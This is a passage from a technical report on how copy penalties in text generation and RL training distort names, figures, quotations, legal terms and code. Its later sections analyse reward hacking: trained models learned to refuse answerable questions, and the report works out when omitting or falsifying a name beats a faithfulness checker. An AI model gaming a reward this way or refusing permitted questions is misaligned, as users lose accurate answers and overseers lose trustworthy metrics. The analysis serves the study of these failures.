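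The translation result may not carry over to summaries. A German translation and its English source share few words apart from names and figures, so when a source word is one of several likely next words, a German word can usually replace it. A summary is in the same language as its source and, like the ClapNQ answers, may share nearly all its words with it. If all the likely next words are in the source, multiplying them all by 0.7 leaves their order unchanged. The penalty then has an effect only where a likely word is missing from the source, and that word may be invented. Liu and colleagues suggested summarisation as future work but did not test it.

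### A penalty that grows with phrase length

Thompson and Post (2020), in *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation*, produced paraphrases by having a 39-language translation model translate English into English. Without a penalty, the model mostly copied the input exactly or nearly so. They therefore listed every sequence of one to four words in the input. At each step, if the words just written match all but the last word of a listed sequence, the algorithm subtracts $\alpha n^{\beta}$ from the log probability of every token that could begin that last word, where $n$ is the number of words in the sequence.

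At first the researchers penalised matches of one, two, three and four words equally. The output was not fluent, because the algorithm tended to avoid every word in the input, including words such as "the" and "of" that rarely have a substitute. They then set $\beta$ to 4, which gives the four lengths weights of 1, 16, 81 and 256. With $\alpha$ at 0.003, the middle of the three values they tested, a one-word match lowers a token's probability by 0.3%. A word that completes a four-word match also completes the three shorter ones, and the published pseudocode adds the four deductions, which cuts the probability to about 35% of its original value.

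Human judges rated paraphrases of 200 English sentences. At this setting, the method changed as much wording as a paraphraser trained on 50 million artificial examples. It scored 87.5 out of 100 for keeping the meaning, compared with 81.0 for the trained paraphraser, and the judges found 95.0% of its sentences grammatical, compared with 94.5%. Both of the method's scores fell as $\alpha$ rose. In the paper's sample sentence, even the weakest setting changed "warehousing" to "storage", and the strongest also changed the tense, from "are recorded" to "were recorded".

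The algorithm doesn't exempt names or numbers. Thompson and Post note that banning input words is risky because changing a proper noun changes the meaning. They add that developers who use bans often rely on rules of thumb to choose which words to restrict. Their penalty is softer and doesn't need such a list, but a four-word name still loses as much probability as any other four-word phrase. The judges rated the similarity of whole sentences, so their scores don't measure how often a name or number changed.

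### How a name breaks partway through

A writer can avoid a long name by saying "the regulator" instead, but has to decide before starting the name. After "the European Data Protection", only "Board" is right. Penalties computed one token at a time can still lower the probability of that word. The table applies each method to the earlier example, again with "Board" and "Supervisor" as the only candidates. It assumes that each word is one token and that the source contains the Board's full name.

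| Penalty | "Board" | "Supervisor" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 8% |
| Repetition penalty, $\theta$ = 1.2, score of 18.0 for "Board" | 38% | 62% |
| Ban on repeated four-word sequences | 0% | 100% |
| Translation copying penalty, $\alpha$ = 0.7 | 90% | 10% |
| Thompson and Post, $\alpha$ = 0.003 | 81% | 19% |
| Thompson and Post, $\alpha$ = 0.006 | 59% | 41% |

With more candidates, the model might also cut the name short and write "the European Data Protection said". A two-word ban would have acted earlier, blocking "Data" after "European".

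Thompson and Post's weights make the problem worse later in a name. With $\alpha$ at 0.003 and "the" already written, the penalty leaves "European" with 95% of its probability, "Data" with 75%, and "Protection" and "Board" with 35% each. The penalty is therefore weakest at the start of the name, when the model could still refer to the Board another way, and strongest near the end, when it can't. Beam search helps somewhat, since it may keep a version that says "the regulator" and drop the one with the heavily penalized name.

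Names can also break in the middle of a word. Suppose a vocabulary splits "Piccard" into "Picc" and "ard". If the prompt mentions Piccard, a two-token ban lets the model write "Picc" and then blocks "ard", so the pilot might become "Piccoli". Thompson and Post avoid this by applying their penalty only at the start of a word, so the model can finish any word it has begun. They don't protect names of several words in the same way.

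Hugging Face documents a similar difficulty with a tool that raises or lowers the probability of a chosen phrase. The tool adjusts only the probability of the phrase's last token, and only once the earlier tokens are in place. Hugging Face therefore recommends using beam search and also applying the adjustment to the beginning of the phrase.

### Newer measurements

The results above come from older models, and their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent chat models largely no longer need a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding, but that models trained to reason at length still had trouble. The researchers tested two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, on difficult science questions and competition mathematics. Even at its best setting, the repetition penalty left up to about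 4% of outputs stuck in loops when decoding was close to greedy. Stronger settings made the results worse, because the penalty also applied to spaces, full stops and other tokens that any text needs. At 1.5, the strongest setting, R1-Distill-14B solved almost none of the mathematics problems, compared with roughly two-thirds without a penalty.

Their alternative, the LZ penalty, borrows from file compression. It lowers the score of a token that would extend a repeated sequence, and it ignores anything beyond a window of 512 tokens. Looping outputs almost disappeared, and accuracy on the benchmarks held up. But a name that recurs within the window is also a repeated sequence. By the paper's formula and recommended strength, if the Board's full name last appeared about 100 tokens earlier, the probability of "Board" relative to a word new to the window falls to about 7% of what it was. In the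 example above, that would put "Supervisor" ahead by 54% to 46%. These figures are calculated rather than tested, and the benchmarks, which scored answers to science and mathematics questions, wouldn't have measured damage to names. They do acknowledge that the method may do worse when a user asks for deliberate repetition.

Current models can usually copy exactly when nothing interferes. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that frontier models copied random strings accurately but failed on strings made of one repeated character. Given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes too few, and once nothing. Reference numbers rarely look like that, so if a current model miscopies one while a penalty is on, the penalty is a likely cause.

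### Immediate and learned effects

A penalty during generation applies from the first output to every span that matches its rule, while a reward penalty changes the model's behavior only over many training updates. A model in training could in principle learn to copy a name despite the deduction, if the rest of the reward gives enough weight to accuracy. A fixed factor of 0.7 during generation penalizes the name by the same amount no matter how often the result is wrong.

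The fixed factor is easier to undo than a reward penalty. A user can turn it off for a contract and on again for a news story by changing one setting, and some tools also accept a list of exempt tokens. The effect of a reward penalty stays in the model's weights, so a user who needs an exact clause has to rely on an instruction, which may not override it.

A reward can also be calculated once the answer is complete, with deductions only for heavy copying. Fang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy when reasoning through long arithmetic problems stayed between 55% and 64% as long as less than 40% of its ten-token windows came from the prompt, and fell when the share was higher. A reward that started deducting at 40% would not penalize an answer for a few names and one quotation. The word-by-word penalties here have no such allowance, so they penalize the first copied name in an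 otherwise original answer as much as the same name in a pasted page.

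## What happens to names, numbers, quotations, code and legal wording

Whether a copy penalty damages a span that must be copied exactly depends partly on the span's length, which determines whether the overlap measure matches it at all. It also depends on whether the model has a correct alternative. The table shows the effect of length by giving the number of windows that still match after a model has changed every word around the span. The count ignores punctuation and treats 1,482 as one word.

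| Span | Words | 3-word matches | 5-word matches | 10-word matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,482 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bertrand Piccard | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| signal to noise | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| European Data Protection Board | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the tenant shall give written notice | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| `if balance < 0: raise ValueError("Insufficient funds")` | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Strathern's sentence about measures | 13 | 11 | 9 | 4 |

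A penalty on single copied words affects names, numbers, quotations, code and legal wording, whether it applies during generation or to the finished text. A test for five copied words in a row catches shorter spans only when the model also copies the words next to them.

### Names and numbers

A writer can replace "large" with "big", but a name like Bertrand Piccard or a number like 1,482 has no synonym. A model that avoids the exact name or figure has to leave it out, describe it more vaguely or get it wrong. The next table compares the short summary from the data-protection example with a vaguer version and a wrong one. The copy share is the proportion of words inside five-word matches.

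| Sentence | Shared words | Copy share |
|---|---|---|
| The European Data Protection Board cited 1,482 complaints on 12 May 2025. | 11 of 12 (92%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| A European regulator cited more than a thousand complaints. | 2 of 9 (22%) | 0% |
| The European Data Protection Supervisor cited 1,428 complaints on 12 May 2025. | 9 of 12 (75%) | 0% |

The accurate sentence scores worst on both measures. The vaguer sentence is true, but a reader can't use it to find the announcement or to compare the number of complaints with another year's. The wrong sentence contains two errors, and changing "Board" to "Supervisor" was enough to reduce its copy share to zero.

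A harmless change would also have avoided the penalty. "A European Data Protection Board statement cited 1,482 complaints" contains no five-word match, because the word before the name is now "a". The model can therefore keep the name without losing reward under a five-word test, but not under a single-word overlap test, which counts every word of the name wherever it appears.

Someone who reads only the summary can see that "a European regulator" is vague, but can't see that a name is missing or that two digits have been swapped. Software that has the source can search it for each figure in the summary, which would catch 1,428 in place of 1,482. This test would still pass "1,482 regulators", where the figure is right but the thing it counts is wrong. A checker that judges whether the source supports each sentence should reject both errors, but it won't report omissions, because it checks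 only what the summary includes.

Changing the format of a number or date can reduce the copy penalty, because people write them in several ways, but names usually don't have this flexibility. "May 12, 2025" has the same three words as "12 May 2025" but breaks up the copied run. Under the TorchMetrics default, which splits 1,482 at the comma, deleting the comma is enough to prevent a match. These changes lower the penalty without losing information, but they don't make the text more original. Other changes are risky, such as writing 12/05/2025, which a British reader takes as 12 May and an American reader takes as 5 December. For names, the main alternative is an abbreviation such as EDPB, which helps only readers who already know it.

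### Names and numbers in rewritten news

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) gives some idea of how much wording a model can change while keeping the names. It studies whether language models treat several copies of one news story as independent confirmation of it. The researchers needed a way to recognise copies, including those reworded by another model, so they had three models (phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each rewrite 200 English news articles as a different newspaper might report them. The prompt told the models to "keep every fact, name and number". The researchers didn't train the rewriting models or use a copy penalty.

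They first tried to recognise the copies by shared wording. Their detector listed the distinct five-word sequences in two texts and linked the texts if at least 60% of the combined list occurred in both. It linked 92% of reprints that had lost their agency credit, first line and last 30%, but none of the 600 rewrites. For phi4, the median overlap was 4% of the combined list, or roughly 8 or 9% of the rewrite's own five-word sequences, which is close to the 10% for the first data-protection rewrite.

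They then compared names and numbers. Software extracted the people, organisations, places, dates, amounts and similar items from the first 2,500 characters of each article, along with any quoted passages. The novelty of a later report $r$ relative to an earlier one $o$ is the share of its items that the earlier report lacks:

$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

Here $E(r)$ is the set of items in the later report and $E(o)$ the set in the earlier one. The researchers called a report a copy if its novelty was below 0.4, a threshold they had fixed in advance. For comparison, two of them labelled pairs of articles about the same event without seeing the scores. They agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports and that 63 shared a source, such as an agency story.

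| Later report | Median novelty | Classed as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| phi4 rewrite | 0.21 | 91% |
| phi4 rewrite with invented details added | 0.31 | 74% |
| Published article from the same source | 0.57 | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 0.68 | 1% |

The test also caught 81% of Llama 3.2's rewrites and 90% of Gemini's. A randomly chosen rewrite has lower novelty than a randomly chosen independent report 98 or 99% of the time, depending on the rewriter. The test is much weaker on articles by journalists who worked from an agency story or a press release, because they usually add names and figures of their own.

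Typical phi4 rewrites thus shared about four-fifths of their names, numbers and quotations with the original, but less than a tenth of their five-word sequences. A penalty on long runs would barely affect such a text. A penalty on single words would still penalize the names after the model had done the rewording it was meant to encourage. Weighting rare words more heavily, so that "the" and "of" carry no penalty, could make this worse, because names are often among the rarest words in an article and would be penalized most. Metales and colleagues also tried TF-IDF, a similarity measure with that kind of weighting, and it separated rewrites from the 100 independent reports about as well as the names did.

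The novelty score of 0.21 may include names that were correct. The software required exact matches, so "Piccard" counted as new if the original always gave the full name. The phi4 rewrites were also about a quarter shorter than the originals, so their first 2,500 characters could include names from further down the original article. Omissions don't affect the score, so a rewrite that dropped half of the names and kept the rest intact would have a novelty of zero. The experiment therefore suggests that models can reword heavily and keep most names when a prompt tells them to. It doesn't measure how many names they lost or test what they would do if a reward worked against the prompt.

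In the version with invented details, the researchers told phi4 to add three or four plausible names, numbers, places or quotations. Adding such details would also lower most copy penalties, since an invented name matches nothing in the source and makes the output longer.

Rewording can also mislead a model that checks facts. In another part of the study, four models judged 80 false claims about invented people. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims when three outlets carried identical reports, and 100% when the reports were worded differently. Llama 3.2 did the opposite, accepting 71% with identical reports and 34% with different wording. A copy penalty could therefore cause some fact-checking models to mistake reworded copies of one source for several sources.

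### Technical terms

*Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) collected cases in which published papers had replaced an established scientific term with a string of odd synonyms, which the researchers called a tortured phrase. "Signal to noise" became "flag to clamor", "artificial intelligence" became "counterfeit consciousness", and "random forest", the name of a statistical method that combines many decision trees, became "irregular timberland".

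Every established term in their table has two or three words, too few to fill a five-word window. A three-word window matches "mean square error", but changing one word avoids the match, as in the tortured phrase "mean square blunder".

The 2021 paper suggests that authors had misused software for translation, rewriting or text generation, but the researchers couldn't tell which kind. They ran a detector of machine-written text on 389 abstracts from *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, the journal with the most tortured phrases. The detector gave 81% of them a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 3% of about 139,000 other abstracts from the same publisher. But 36% of a sample that Google Translate had translated from Chinese into English also scored that high, so the researchers couldn't determine the cause from a high score.

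Later accounts are more definite. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) attributes tortured phrases to paraphrasing tools that people use to escape plagiarism detection, mostly in articles from paper mills, companies that produce fake papers for money. It rejects the idea that the phrases come from non-native English speakers. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) names SpinBot as one of these paraphrasing tools. *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026), an article from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, adds that tortured phrases predate AI technology.

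A plagiarism detector affects an author much as a copy penalty affects a model, because both discourage shared wording even where the text needs it. Cabanac and colleagues found one paper where the original was available for comparison. The paper was about nursing after heart-valve surgery, but part of it described a water-leak detector and came from an electronics website. The part number MAX934, the 1.2-volt reference and the current of 6 microamps, all written with digits, survived the rewriting, but the figure written in words did not. In the original, the probe's resistance falls below "a few hundred kilohms" when it gets wet. In the paper, this became "less than one hundred, reduced to several kilo-ohms".

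By early 2025, a screening program that Cabanac built had flagged more than 18,000 articles with at least five different tortured phrases each, and publishers had retracted about 2,900 of them, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences*. The program searches 130 million publications every week and has contributed to more than 1,000 retractions, Cabanac writes in *Problematic Paper Screener*. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported that IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers. One of them used "savvy lattices" for "smart grids" and "shrewd homes" for "smart homes".

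These papers had all passed some form of peer review, but that is weak evidence that careful readers miss the phrases. The reviewing at *Microprocessors and Microsystems* may have been superficial, since the median time from submission to acceptance was 25 days in early 2021, down from 108 a year earlier.

Anyone who knows the subject will notice that "irregular timberland" is wrong. Other substitutes are harder to spot because they are ordinary English. IRIT, the computer science institute in Toulouse that hosts the screening program, publishes the search phrases in *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*. It includes 6,545 tortured phrases and a separate list of wording that is only suspect. The last two rows below come from that separate list.

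| Phrase | Established term | Papers retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| brain organization | neural network | 25,353 |
| characterization problems | classification problems | 5,171 |
| objective language | target language | 4,224 |
| European distance | Euclidean distance | 2,560 |
| weight slope | pressure gradient | 1,429 |

The counts are raw search results and include innocent uses. A neuroscientist, for example, can use "brain organization" literally. IRIT's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* therefore picks out articles with at least five of the phrases, or with one that is obviously wrong. It would not flag a summary with a single plausible substitute.

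Automatic detection is unreliable even for known phrases. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) built a second detector from the same list and compared it with the first in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*. Both detectors flagged the same 1,948 articles, an overlap of only 58%. Of the first 200 results the researchers examined, 48 were false positives and 52 were false negatives. Phrases that nobody has listed yet are even harder to detect. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024) used language models to look for them in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*. Their best method found 87% of the tortured phrases in their test data, but 39% of the phrases it flagged were not tortured.

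Tortured phrases are only an analogy for the effect of a copy penalty. People chose to run the software that produced them, and it typically swapped one word at a time. A language model uses context and would give "irregular timberland" a tiny probability in a paper on statistics, so training would have to raise that probability a lot before the phrase appeared. The counts also don't give a failure rate, because the screening program finds papers in which the software garbled a term but not those in which it left the terms unchanged. A model under a copy penalty seems more likely to write a phrase such as "characterization problems", or to describe the term instead of using it. "A method that combines many decision trees" is correct, but it fits several methods, and the reader has to guess which one the source named.

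Avila and Crego (2024) state in *SYSTRAN @ WMT24 Non-Repetitive Translation Task* that expressions in highly specialised fields have precise meanings and can't be reworded. Their example is a sentence containing both "congenital muscular dystrophy" and "muscular hypotonia". A system that avoided repeating "muscular" would have to alter an established medical term.

Avila and Crego studied repetition within a translation, not copying from a source. They trained a system to translate Japanese into English without needless repetition, using a penalty that multiplied the target probability of each unwanted repeat by one millionth. On 470 test sentences, the number of repetitions that spoiled the style fell from 77 to 60, and agreement with the reference translations did not fall. They report that the system kept most of the acceptable repetitions, but they give no separate figure for technical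 terms.

### Quotations

Quotations range from two or three words to a whole paragraph, and more kinds of copy penalty apply to longer ones.

Unlike a name, a quotation can be paraphrased without quotation marks. For example, a model can accurately report Strathern's warning that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. A paraphrase is enough when only the idea matters, but not when the wording itself is at issue, as with an apology, a threat or a disputed promise.

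The harm comes when a model changes the words and keeps the marks. The marks give the quotation no protection in most overlap software, and two small changes are enough to escape a five-word test:

> "When a measure becomes the target, it ceases to make a good measure."

Strathern wrote "a target" and "to be". Eleven of the thirteen words are still hers and in her order, but no five in a row match the original, so the copy share falls from 100% to zero. The altered version means nearly the same, so a checker that compares meanings would probably accept it. Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, so a reader would need the original to notice the change.

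Quotations are the easiest to verify of all the text that must be copied exactly. Quotation marks show where each one begins and ends, so a program can search the source for every quoted passage and report any it doesn't find. It has to allow for accepted edits, such as an ellipsis or a word in square brackets. A quotation that the writer has translated needs a different check.

Metales and colleagues measured whether shared quotations alone could separate rewrites from independent reports. A rewrite scored as the more similar text only 52 to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This doesn't show that the models altered the quotations, because independent reporters at the same press conference may quote the same sentence, and some articles may have no quotations. The software also compared only the first 40 characters of each quoted passage, so it would have treated a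 quotation that began one word later as new. It would have counted a version of Strathern's sentence that ended in "a useful measure" as an exact match, because the first 40 characters end partway through "ceases".

None of the penalty experiments described so far counted altered quotations. The evidence that a penalty would alter them comes from how the measures work.

### Legal wording

In legal text, a single verb can create a duty, and the meaning of a fifty-word clause can depend on every word. Short spans are easier to alter unnoticed, because a model can't easily replace a whole clause without a visible difference, but nearly all the important words inside it have fluent substitutes of about the same length. The examples below are invented, apart from the terms "controller" and "processor". Under European data-protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and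 a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

| Original | Substitute | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant shall give notice | The tenant may give notice | A duty becomes an option |
| The controller shall erase the data | The processor shall erase the data | The duty moves to a different company |
| Written notice | Notice | A telephone call might be enough |
| Without undue delay | Immediately | The deadline becomes stricter |
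| Within 30 days | Within a month | The deadline can move by up to two days |

Replacing "shall" with "must" keeps the duty, which is why the data-protection rewrite counted as faithful. The change may even improve a plain-language summary for tenants. But in a contract that uses "shall" everywhere else, a single "must" can lead to a dispute over whether the drafter meant something different, because lawyers tend to read a change of term as a change of meaning.

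The usual advice against repetition is dangerous in legal text, where readers may take a change of word as a change of meaning. Avila and Crego print a sample sentence from the translation task in which a Japanese word for "product" occurs twice. The English version has "models" the first time and "products" the second. This reads well in a news story, but in a supply contract it could look like two categories of goods, with a warranty that covers only one of them.

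Repetition penalties can cause this kind of error even without a source document. A frequency penalty, for example, subtracts a set amount from a token's score for each time the token already appears in the output. Suppose a model is drafting a contract and has written "shall" twenty times and "may" not at all. Without a penalty, it would give "shall" a probability of 95% at the next clause and "may" 5%. With a frequency penalty of 0.1, the deduction for "shall" is 2, and its probability falls to 72%. With a penalty of 0.2, it falls to 26%, and "may" becomes the likelier word. The errors would appear only in the later clauses, so a reader who checked just the first page would miss them.

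If a summary changes "shall" in a lease to "may", a lawyer with both texts can spot the change, but a tenant with only the summary can't. A similarity score is a poor automated test, since five of the six words in the lease clause are unchanged. A program could instead list the modal verbs, negations, deadlines and defined terms in each version of the clause and compare the lists, though it would need a rule for harmless pairs such as "shall" and "must". A safer summary explains the clause in plain words and then quotes it in full, but an overlap penalty counts the quotation against it.

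The penalty experiments described so far did not report how often a duty changed.

### Code

In code, the text that must be copied exactly can range from one setting name to a whole file. If a user pastes in a 200-line program and asks for the complete program back with one bug fixed, a correct answer will be nearly all copied, and it would get about as bad a score as plagiarism on every measure in this report.

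Some names in code have valid substitutes. If a program defines a variable called `balance`, a model can call it `funds` instead, and the program will still work as long as the model uses the new name everywhere. But names defined outside the program, such as a library's functions, a database's columns, file paths and settings like `repetition_penalty`, have to match letter for letter.

A copy penalty applied during generation acts on one token at a time, so the model may call a variable `balance` on one line and `funds` on the next. A Python program then stops with an error when it reaches the unknown name. If that line handles a rare case, such as a failed payment, the error may not appear until long after the user has accepted the code. A penalty on the finished text can in principle teach a model to rename the variable consistently.

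Bans on repeated sequences are worse, because code repeats itself by design. Many Python loops begin `for i in range(`. If each of those words is one token, a ban on repeated four-token sequences lets the model write this opening once, then blocks `range` after `for i in` in the next loop. Naming the counter `j` would have avoided the ban, but the model had to choose that name two words earlier. If the ban also counts the prompt, a loop with the same opening in the user's code blocks `range` even in the model's first loop.

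Overlap measures designed for prose also fail to reflect which changes matter. The line of code in the table at the start of this section raises an error when a balance is below zero. Changing `<` to `<=` makes it raise an error at zero too, but software that strips punctuation finds the same seven words in both versions and reports a perfect copy. Renaming `balance` lowers the overlap, even though the program runs the same way.

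Unlike names, numbers, quotations and legal wording, code can be tested by running it. A compiler or interpreter rejects most broken syntax, and automated tests catch many wrong results. These checks can miss a substitute that is valid but behaves differently, such as `balance <= 0` for `balance < 0` when no test covers an empty account.

The closest evidence from the penalty experiments described so far comes from the mathematics tests by Ginart and colleagues, where a strong repetition penalty did damage partly through its effect on spaces and full stops. Code depends at least as much on such tokens, including brackets, colons and indentation. It is therefore probably at least as vulnerable, though this is an inference, and milder penalties could do much less damage.

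Many coding assistants send edits instead of whole files. An edit quotes the lines to be replaced and then gives the new lines, and a program searches the file for the quoted lines. The model copies far less text this way, but small copying errors matter more. If it changes one character in the quoted lines, the search usually fails and the program can't apply the edit, though the user finds out at once.

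## How a trained model responds to a copy penalty

A model in training can reduce its overlap with a source by keeping a name and rewording the text around it, leaving the name out, writing a wrong name, or declining to answer. Only the first keeps the information intact. Which one the model learns depends on what else the reward measures, and a reward for supported sentences measures little besides support.

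### Four models trained with and without the penalty

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B to answer questions from retrieved passages. The 3,689 training questions came from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested the models on other questions from those two collections and on questions from three collections not used in training: ClapNQ, ELI5 (requests for plain explanations) and ExpertQA (questions from experts).

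Each model wrote eight answers to each training question. A checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, estimated the probability that the passages supported each sentence, and a sentence counted as supported at 0.5 or more. The reward $R(y)$ was the share of supported sentences in answer $y$. The penalised runs subtracted the deduction for copy share described earlier, which made the reward $R(y) - \lambda c(y)$. The weight $\lambda$ ranged from 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.123 for Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers set it from the gap in support rates between copied and self-written sentences in each model's own samples, and didn't tune it.

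Each model had a control run with the same settings, including a KL penalty, but no copy penalty. The control run is a better comparison than the untrained model because the faithfulness reward changes a model's behaviour even without a copy penalty.

The prompt and questions limit how far the results apply to text that must be reproduced exactly. The prompt included instructions to answer "in your own words" and to say so if the passages did not contain the answer. No question called for a quotation, and the models could always decline to answer.

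### Refusals in place of copied text

The penalty reduced copying. On ASQA, Qwen3.5-9B's copy share fell from 38.8% before training to 11.8%. But the model also declined 64.5% of the questions, up from 6.1%, and its average answer shrank from 74 words to 37. Of the supported sentences it wrote itself, 67.4% were vacuous, up from 21.5%. A vacuous sentence is so uninformative that the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Most of the new vacuous sentences are probably refusals, since the refusal rate and the vacuous rate are within seven points of each other on all five collections.

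Many of the refusals were wrong. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, found that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47.2% of the penalised models' refusals, compared with about 15% of the untrained models' refusals. One question was what Linux is and why it is popular. Linux was described as an operating system in one retrieved passage and as secure, fast and reliable in another. The penalised Qwen3.5-9B replied that the passages did not contain the answer.

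The model probably learned to refuse because refusals earn a high reward. Its average reward on ASQA was 0.92 before the copying deduction. If that is an average over answers, refusals must have averaged at least 0.88, even if every other answer earned the full 1.0. The checker evidently accepts most refusals as supported. A refusal also copies almost nothing, whereas an answer with the original copy share of 38.8% loses 0.028 to the deduction and may also contain an unsupported sentence.

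### Exact match as evidence about names and figures

ASQA includes short reference answers, typically names, dates or numbers. The exact-match score is the percentage of these that appear word for word in the model's answer. It is the study's closest measure of damage to text that must be copied exactly. Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 45.5 to 20.2, but refusals also lower the score because they contain none of the reference answers, so the fall doesn't prove that the model changed or dropped names when it did answer.

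To separate the two effects, the last column below shows exact match divided by the share of questions the model answered. This assumes that refusals score zero.

| ASQA results | Copy share | Words | Refusals | Exact match | Exact match when answering* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-9B**, untrained | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| Control | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8 | 49.0 |
| Copy penalty | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2 | 56.9 |
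| **Qwen3.5-4B**, untrained | 38.2% | 84.0 | 5.7% | 46.2 | 49.0 |
| Control | 32.6% | 49.7 | 27.7% | 36.2 | 50.1 |
| Copy penalty | 24.4% | 58.0 | 28.0% | 36.3 | 50.5 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, untrained | 45.4% | 24.1 | 6.9% | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| Control | 50.1% | 21.3 | 3.4% | 34.5 | 35.7 |
| Copy penalty | 14.2% | 13.7 | 10.4% | 28.2 | 31.4 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B**, untrained | 49.3% | 22.4 | 7.0% | 34.7 | 37.3 |
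| Control | 57.9% | 22.5 | 4.7% | 32.4 | 34.0 |
| Copy penalty | 14.7% | 12.6 | 10.0% | 25.8 | 28.7 |

Refusals can account for the whole fall in Qwen3.5-9B's score. It scored higher on the questions it still answered than it had before training, perhaps because those questions were easier. Qwen3.5-4B's results suggest that the penalty doesn't cause every refusal, since its control refused about as often and had almost the same exact match. Across all five collections, the penalised 4B model refused less often than its control, 28.1% against 43.9%. Each control and each penalised result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the sharp rise in Qwen3.5-9B's refusals.

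The Llama results are better evidence of lost names and figures. Exact match fell by 7 and 9 points in these models, and the slight increase in refusals explains little more than one point of each loss. Measured against the controls, the losses are smaller but still more than 6 points.

However, the Llama models' responses also became more than 40% shorter, which leaves less room for the short answers. Shortening can reduce exact match even when a model copies freely. Without a KL penalty or a copy penalty, GRPO cut Qwen3.5-9B's responses to 14 words and its exact match to 27.6, while its copy share rose to 72.8%. The penalised Llama models lost a fifth to about a quarter of their exact match, much less than they lost in length, so they apparently dropped other words faster than the short answers.

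The copy penalty also couldn't detect most short answers by themselves, because they have fewer than five words. A short name can still be part of a longer match, as one printed example shows. Asked what kind of series Game of Thrones is, the control version of Llama-3.2-3B answered "Game of Thrones is a fantasy series." The first five words also occur in a retrieved passage about the board game of the same name. At that model's weight, the deduction for the match would be 0.088, which is large for a short, correct sentence. The penalised version wrote "The series is a fantasy series", which matches nothing. The penalty may not be why the name is missing, because the untrained model's answer left it out too.

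A better test would compare each answer with its passages and separately count the names the model kept, omitted and changed. Exact match doesn't distinguish omitted names from changed ones.

### How much a missing or false name earns

The reward formula itself gives some indication of what a penalised model should learn. The data-protection sentence from the earlier comparison of measures has 10 of its 24 words inside five-word matches. If an answer's sentences are all the same length, each one contributes equally to the reward and to the copying deduction. With Qwen3.5-9B's weight, avoiding all ten matched words saves

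$$0.071 \times \frac{10}{24} \approx 0.030$$

of that sentence's share of the reward.

Suppose the model avoids the matches by writing something false, and let $q$ be the probability that the checker catches it. A caught sentence loses its whole share, so the change raises the expected reward only if $q$ is below 3.0%. If the model changes only the Board's name, which accounts for five of the ten words, the threshold is 1.5%. Llama-3.2-3B's larger weight raises the threshold for all ten words to about 5%.

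Leaving the name out reduces the penalty by the same amount without that risk. The checker should accept "a European regulator" because it is true, and the reward doesn't measure how much useful information an answer contains. Rewording the text around the name is harmless and reduces the penalty just as much, but the reward gives the model no reason to prefer it to the omission.

With the checker in place, most false names should not increase the model's reward. Pham and colleagues report that the checker has a balanced accuracy of 0.75 against human labels on RAGTruth. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rate at which the checker rejects unsupported sentences and the rate at which it accepts supported ones. At 0.75, it rejects unsupported sentences 50 percentage points more often than supported ones, far above the 3-point threshold. But the labels cover every kind of error, and a checker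 could be much worse at detecting "Supervisor" in place of "Board".

### How GRPO changes the calculation

GRPO doesn't use the 0.030 directly. As the lease clause example showed, a small deduction can determine the update when the answers score the same on everything else.

If four answers in a group of eight accurate, supported one-sentence answers contain the ten matched words, those four earn 0.970 and get an advantage of −1. The other four earn 1.000 and get +1. If one of the four without the matches is instead unsupported and earns zero, the remaining three get +0.43, the four with the matches get +0.34, and the unsupported answer gets −2.64. The deduction has little effect on the advantages in the second group because the unsupported answer makes the standard deviation much larger.

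Standardisation also changes when a false name pays. Suppose seven of the eight answers name the Board correctly and earn 0.970, while the eighth avoids the ten words with a false statement. If the checker misses the error, the eighth answer earns 1.000, and its advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about +2.65. If the checker catches it, the answer earns zero and gets about −2.65. The loss in reward is more than thirty times the gain, but the two advantages are the same size, because any single answer that differs from seven identical ones gets $\pm\sqrt{7}$. Its expected advantage is therefore

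$$2.65\,(1 - 2q)$$

which is positive until the checker catches half of such errors. By this calculation, the threshold in a tied group is 50% instead of 3%. The checker's balanced accuracy of 0.75 implies that it catches at least half of errors in general, so it might catch fewer than half of the subtle ones. An omission still gets +2.65 every time, so it remains the safer way for the model to raise its score.

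Ties like these seem to be common. In samples from untrained models, a third of all sentences and half of the copied ones had an advantage of zero under the plain faithfulness reward, because their answer's reward equalled the group average. In most of those cases, all eight answers had presumably tied. A copy penalty breaks the tie, so differences in copying alone determine which answers the update favours.

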